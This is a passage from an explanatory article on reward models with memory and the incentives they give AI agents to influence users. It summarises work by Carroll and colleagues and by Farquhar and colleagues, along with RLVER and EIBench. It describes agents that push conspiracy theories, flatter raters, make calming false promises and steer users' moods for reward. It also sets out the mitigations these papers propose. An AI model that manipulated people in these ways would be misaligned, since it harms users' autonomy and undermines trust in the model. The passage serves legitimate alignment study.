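A reward model with memory can represent this rating exactly. It stores the best day so far, $p$, and the enjoyment of the previous day, and gives the reward

$$r_t = \tfrac12\big[\max(p, x_t) - p\big] + \tfrac12\big[x_t - x_{t-1}\big].$$

If both stored values start at 0, these rewards add up to the final rating. On the fourth day of the uneven holiday, an agent with access to the memory can read from it that the peak is already 10, so it can save the remaining budget for the last day. It will choose the uneven holiday, although the traveller enjoys the steady one more in total.

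Correcting for the bias would mean maximising the sum of $x_t$. This requires a reward model that separates how much the traveller enjoyed each day from how the traveller later combined the days. A network trained on final ratings won't necessarily learn this separation, so designers would have to build it in or ask for ratings during the trip.

Early and colleagues connect this choice to the distinction between experienced and remembered utility, and leave the choice to people with more relevant expertise. They argue that the reward model should include the bias either way. This seems right, since a model that ignores the bias would attribute the uneven holiday's high rating to the wrong days.

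Some systems explicitly aim to change the user's state, so their designers' main decision is which changes to reward. *RLVER* (2025) trains a language model to be empathetic by having it talk to a simulated user whose emotion score, from 0 to 100, changes after every reply. The final score is the reward. *EIBench* (2026) tracks both how upset the simulated user is and how willing the user is to trust and engage with the model, because a reply can relieve an emotion without improving the relationship. For example, a false promise could calm the user but make them less willing to trust the model.

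### Eight ways to score a changing person

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the general problem as a "dynamic reward MDP". This model has an environment state $s$ and a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change both, through transition probabilities $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can score any action, including actions taken while the person was in a different cognitive state.

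In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the actions differently:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

If Bob scores each action as he is at that step, showing him conspiracy theories at all $H$ steps earns $100H - 200$, because natural Bob scores the first one. Doing nothing earns $10H$, so influencing him gives more reward from $H = 3$ onwards. In an endless, discounted version, it gives more reward if $\gamma$ is above 0.55. Early and colleagues used 0.99.

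The augmented state $(s, h)$ doesn't determine which version of Bob should score an action. Carroll and colleagues note that simply adding $\theta$ to the state most naturally leads to scoring each action by the current $\theta$, which is one contestable choice among several. The reward $R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$ used with learned memories goes further by using the memory after the action has updated it. If $h$ represents Bob's state, then even the action that influences Bob is scored by the influenced Bob, so the policy is rewarded for influencing him from the first step.

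Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column below shows what each recommends if Bob starts in his natural state and there are at least three steps:

| Objective | Who scores each action | Result for Bob | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Influence | Often rewards influence |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Ignores all earlier objections |
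| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the AI | Do nothing | Gives up on improving on natural change |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that moment, but the AI must leave their natural development unchanged | Do nothing | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
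| Privileged reward | One version chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Someone has to decide which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version must do at least as well as with inaction | Do nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Choosing the initial reward doesn't always prevent influence. In another of the paper's examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. To maximise his initial reward, the policy would encourage him to become a poet and keep him a poet, however unhappy he is.

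Changing the planning horizon isn't a reliable solution either. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late. But clickbait raises engagement now and reduces trust later, so only an agent with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it.

Rewards and transitions alone don't determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, whose rewards are identical to Bob's. She is tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she has started. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, yet any rule based only on rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful in many settings. They still hope for acceptable compromises,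 since people manage to help one another without having solved this problem.

The timing of the labels affects which objective a reward model represents. If people rate a whole episode after it ends, the step rewards add up to the person's judgment at the end, whatever $h$ represented along the way. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training of language models on human preferences to this final-reward objective, and suggest that it can encourage flattery and other ways of winning over the rater.

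### Does hiding the memory help?

The main reason to show the policy $h$ is that a policy without it can miss most of the available reward. The policy may also need $h$ to treat people well. For example, a robot chauffeur can drive more gently if $h$ indicates that its passenger is tense. Steering the memory is also often the task itself. In the corridor, fetching the key means changing $h$ from 0 to 1, and the same equations describe changing a mood.

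The argument for hiding $h$ is that precise steering needs feedback. An agent that can't see whether a passenger's mood has changed can't easily time its actions to exploit the change, or retry when an attempt fails. Hiding $h$ can protect against such exploits, as in the corridor with the false key, where it lowers the exploit's return from 2 to 0.5.

In Bob's case, hiding the memory doesn't make steering harder, because the best policy for the real-time reward shows conspiracy theories at every step, whichever state Bob is in. A policy that can't see his state gets the same reward, $100H - 200$, and training still favours it over doing nothing. Hiding $h$ makes steering harder only when the agent has to act differently depending on $h$.

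Even then, a recurrent policy can learn to infer $h$ from its own history. If designers hide $h$ from the policy but give it to the critic, the critic will assign a high value to situations where steering has succeeded, which trains the policy to steer.

The causal diagrams in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) explain why a policy can still have an incentive to steer $h$ when $h$ is hidden from it. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could get a different return by setting that variable independently of everything else. For a single decision, a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a causal path from the action through the variable to the return, whether or not the agent can observe the variable. For a reward model with memory, that path runs from the action through $h$ to the reward, and hiding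 $h$ from the policy doesn't remove it.

Carroll and colleagues compare designing a system that ignores people's susceptibility to influence with trying to make a system fair by removing attributes such as race from its inputs. In both cases, the system can still have the unwanted effect, and its designers lose the means to account for it.

### Scoring as if the memory had not moved

Farquhar and colleagues change the objective instead. They call part of the state delicate if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their agent maximises only the effect of its actions that doesn't pass through the delicate part. To calculate this, the designers replace the delicate state with the values it would have taken by default:

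- **Policy baseline:** simulate how it would evolve under a trusted policy.
- **State baseline:** use a rule for how it normally evolves.
- **Fixed state:** assume that it keeps its current value.

For a memory that represents mood, the reward becomes $R(s_t, a_t, \bar h_{t+1})$, where $\bar h$ is the default memory. The policy can still see the real $h$. If the state is fixed, the chauffeur plans each trip as if the passenger's present mood will last. It drives gently for a tense passenger but calculates no gain from changing the mood.

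Farquhar and colleagues test the idea in a small example. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path. But 10% of its actions are random, and if one of them pushes the person into the river, the agent takes the short path, which is now clear. It therefore responds to the delicate state without using it as a means to a higher reward.

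This combines the advantages of both designs. But if the designers applied it to the whole memory in the corridor, the default memory would always be "no key", so fetching the key would earn nothing and the agent would never do it. They have to separate the parts of $h$ that describe the task from those that describe the person. Training on labels doesn't produce this separation, and an LSTM may mix both kinds of information in the same numbers. Farquhar and colleagues point out that deciding which parts are delicate is also an ethical choice.

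Fixing the current state also preserves the effects of past influence. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories, the agent will calculate that showing him more gains 100 reward and stopping loses 100, so it will continue. Freezing the reward model's weights to prevent hidden-state drift does not hold the state fixed, because a frozen $\delta$ still updates $h$ at every step. The agent can therefore still increase its reward by changing $h$.

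The method removes the policy's incentive to influence people, but the policy can still influence them. In a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever they saw. All three baselines slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift even if the recommender has no incentive to cause it.
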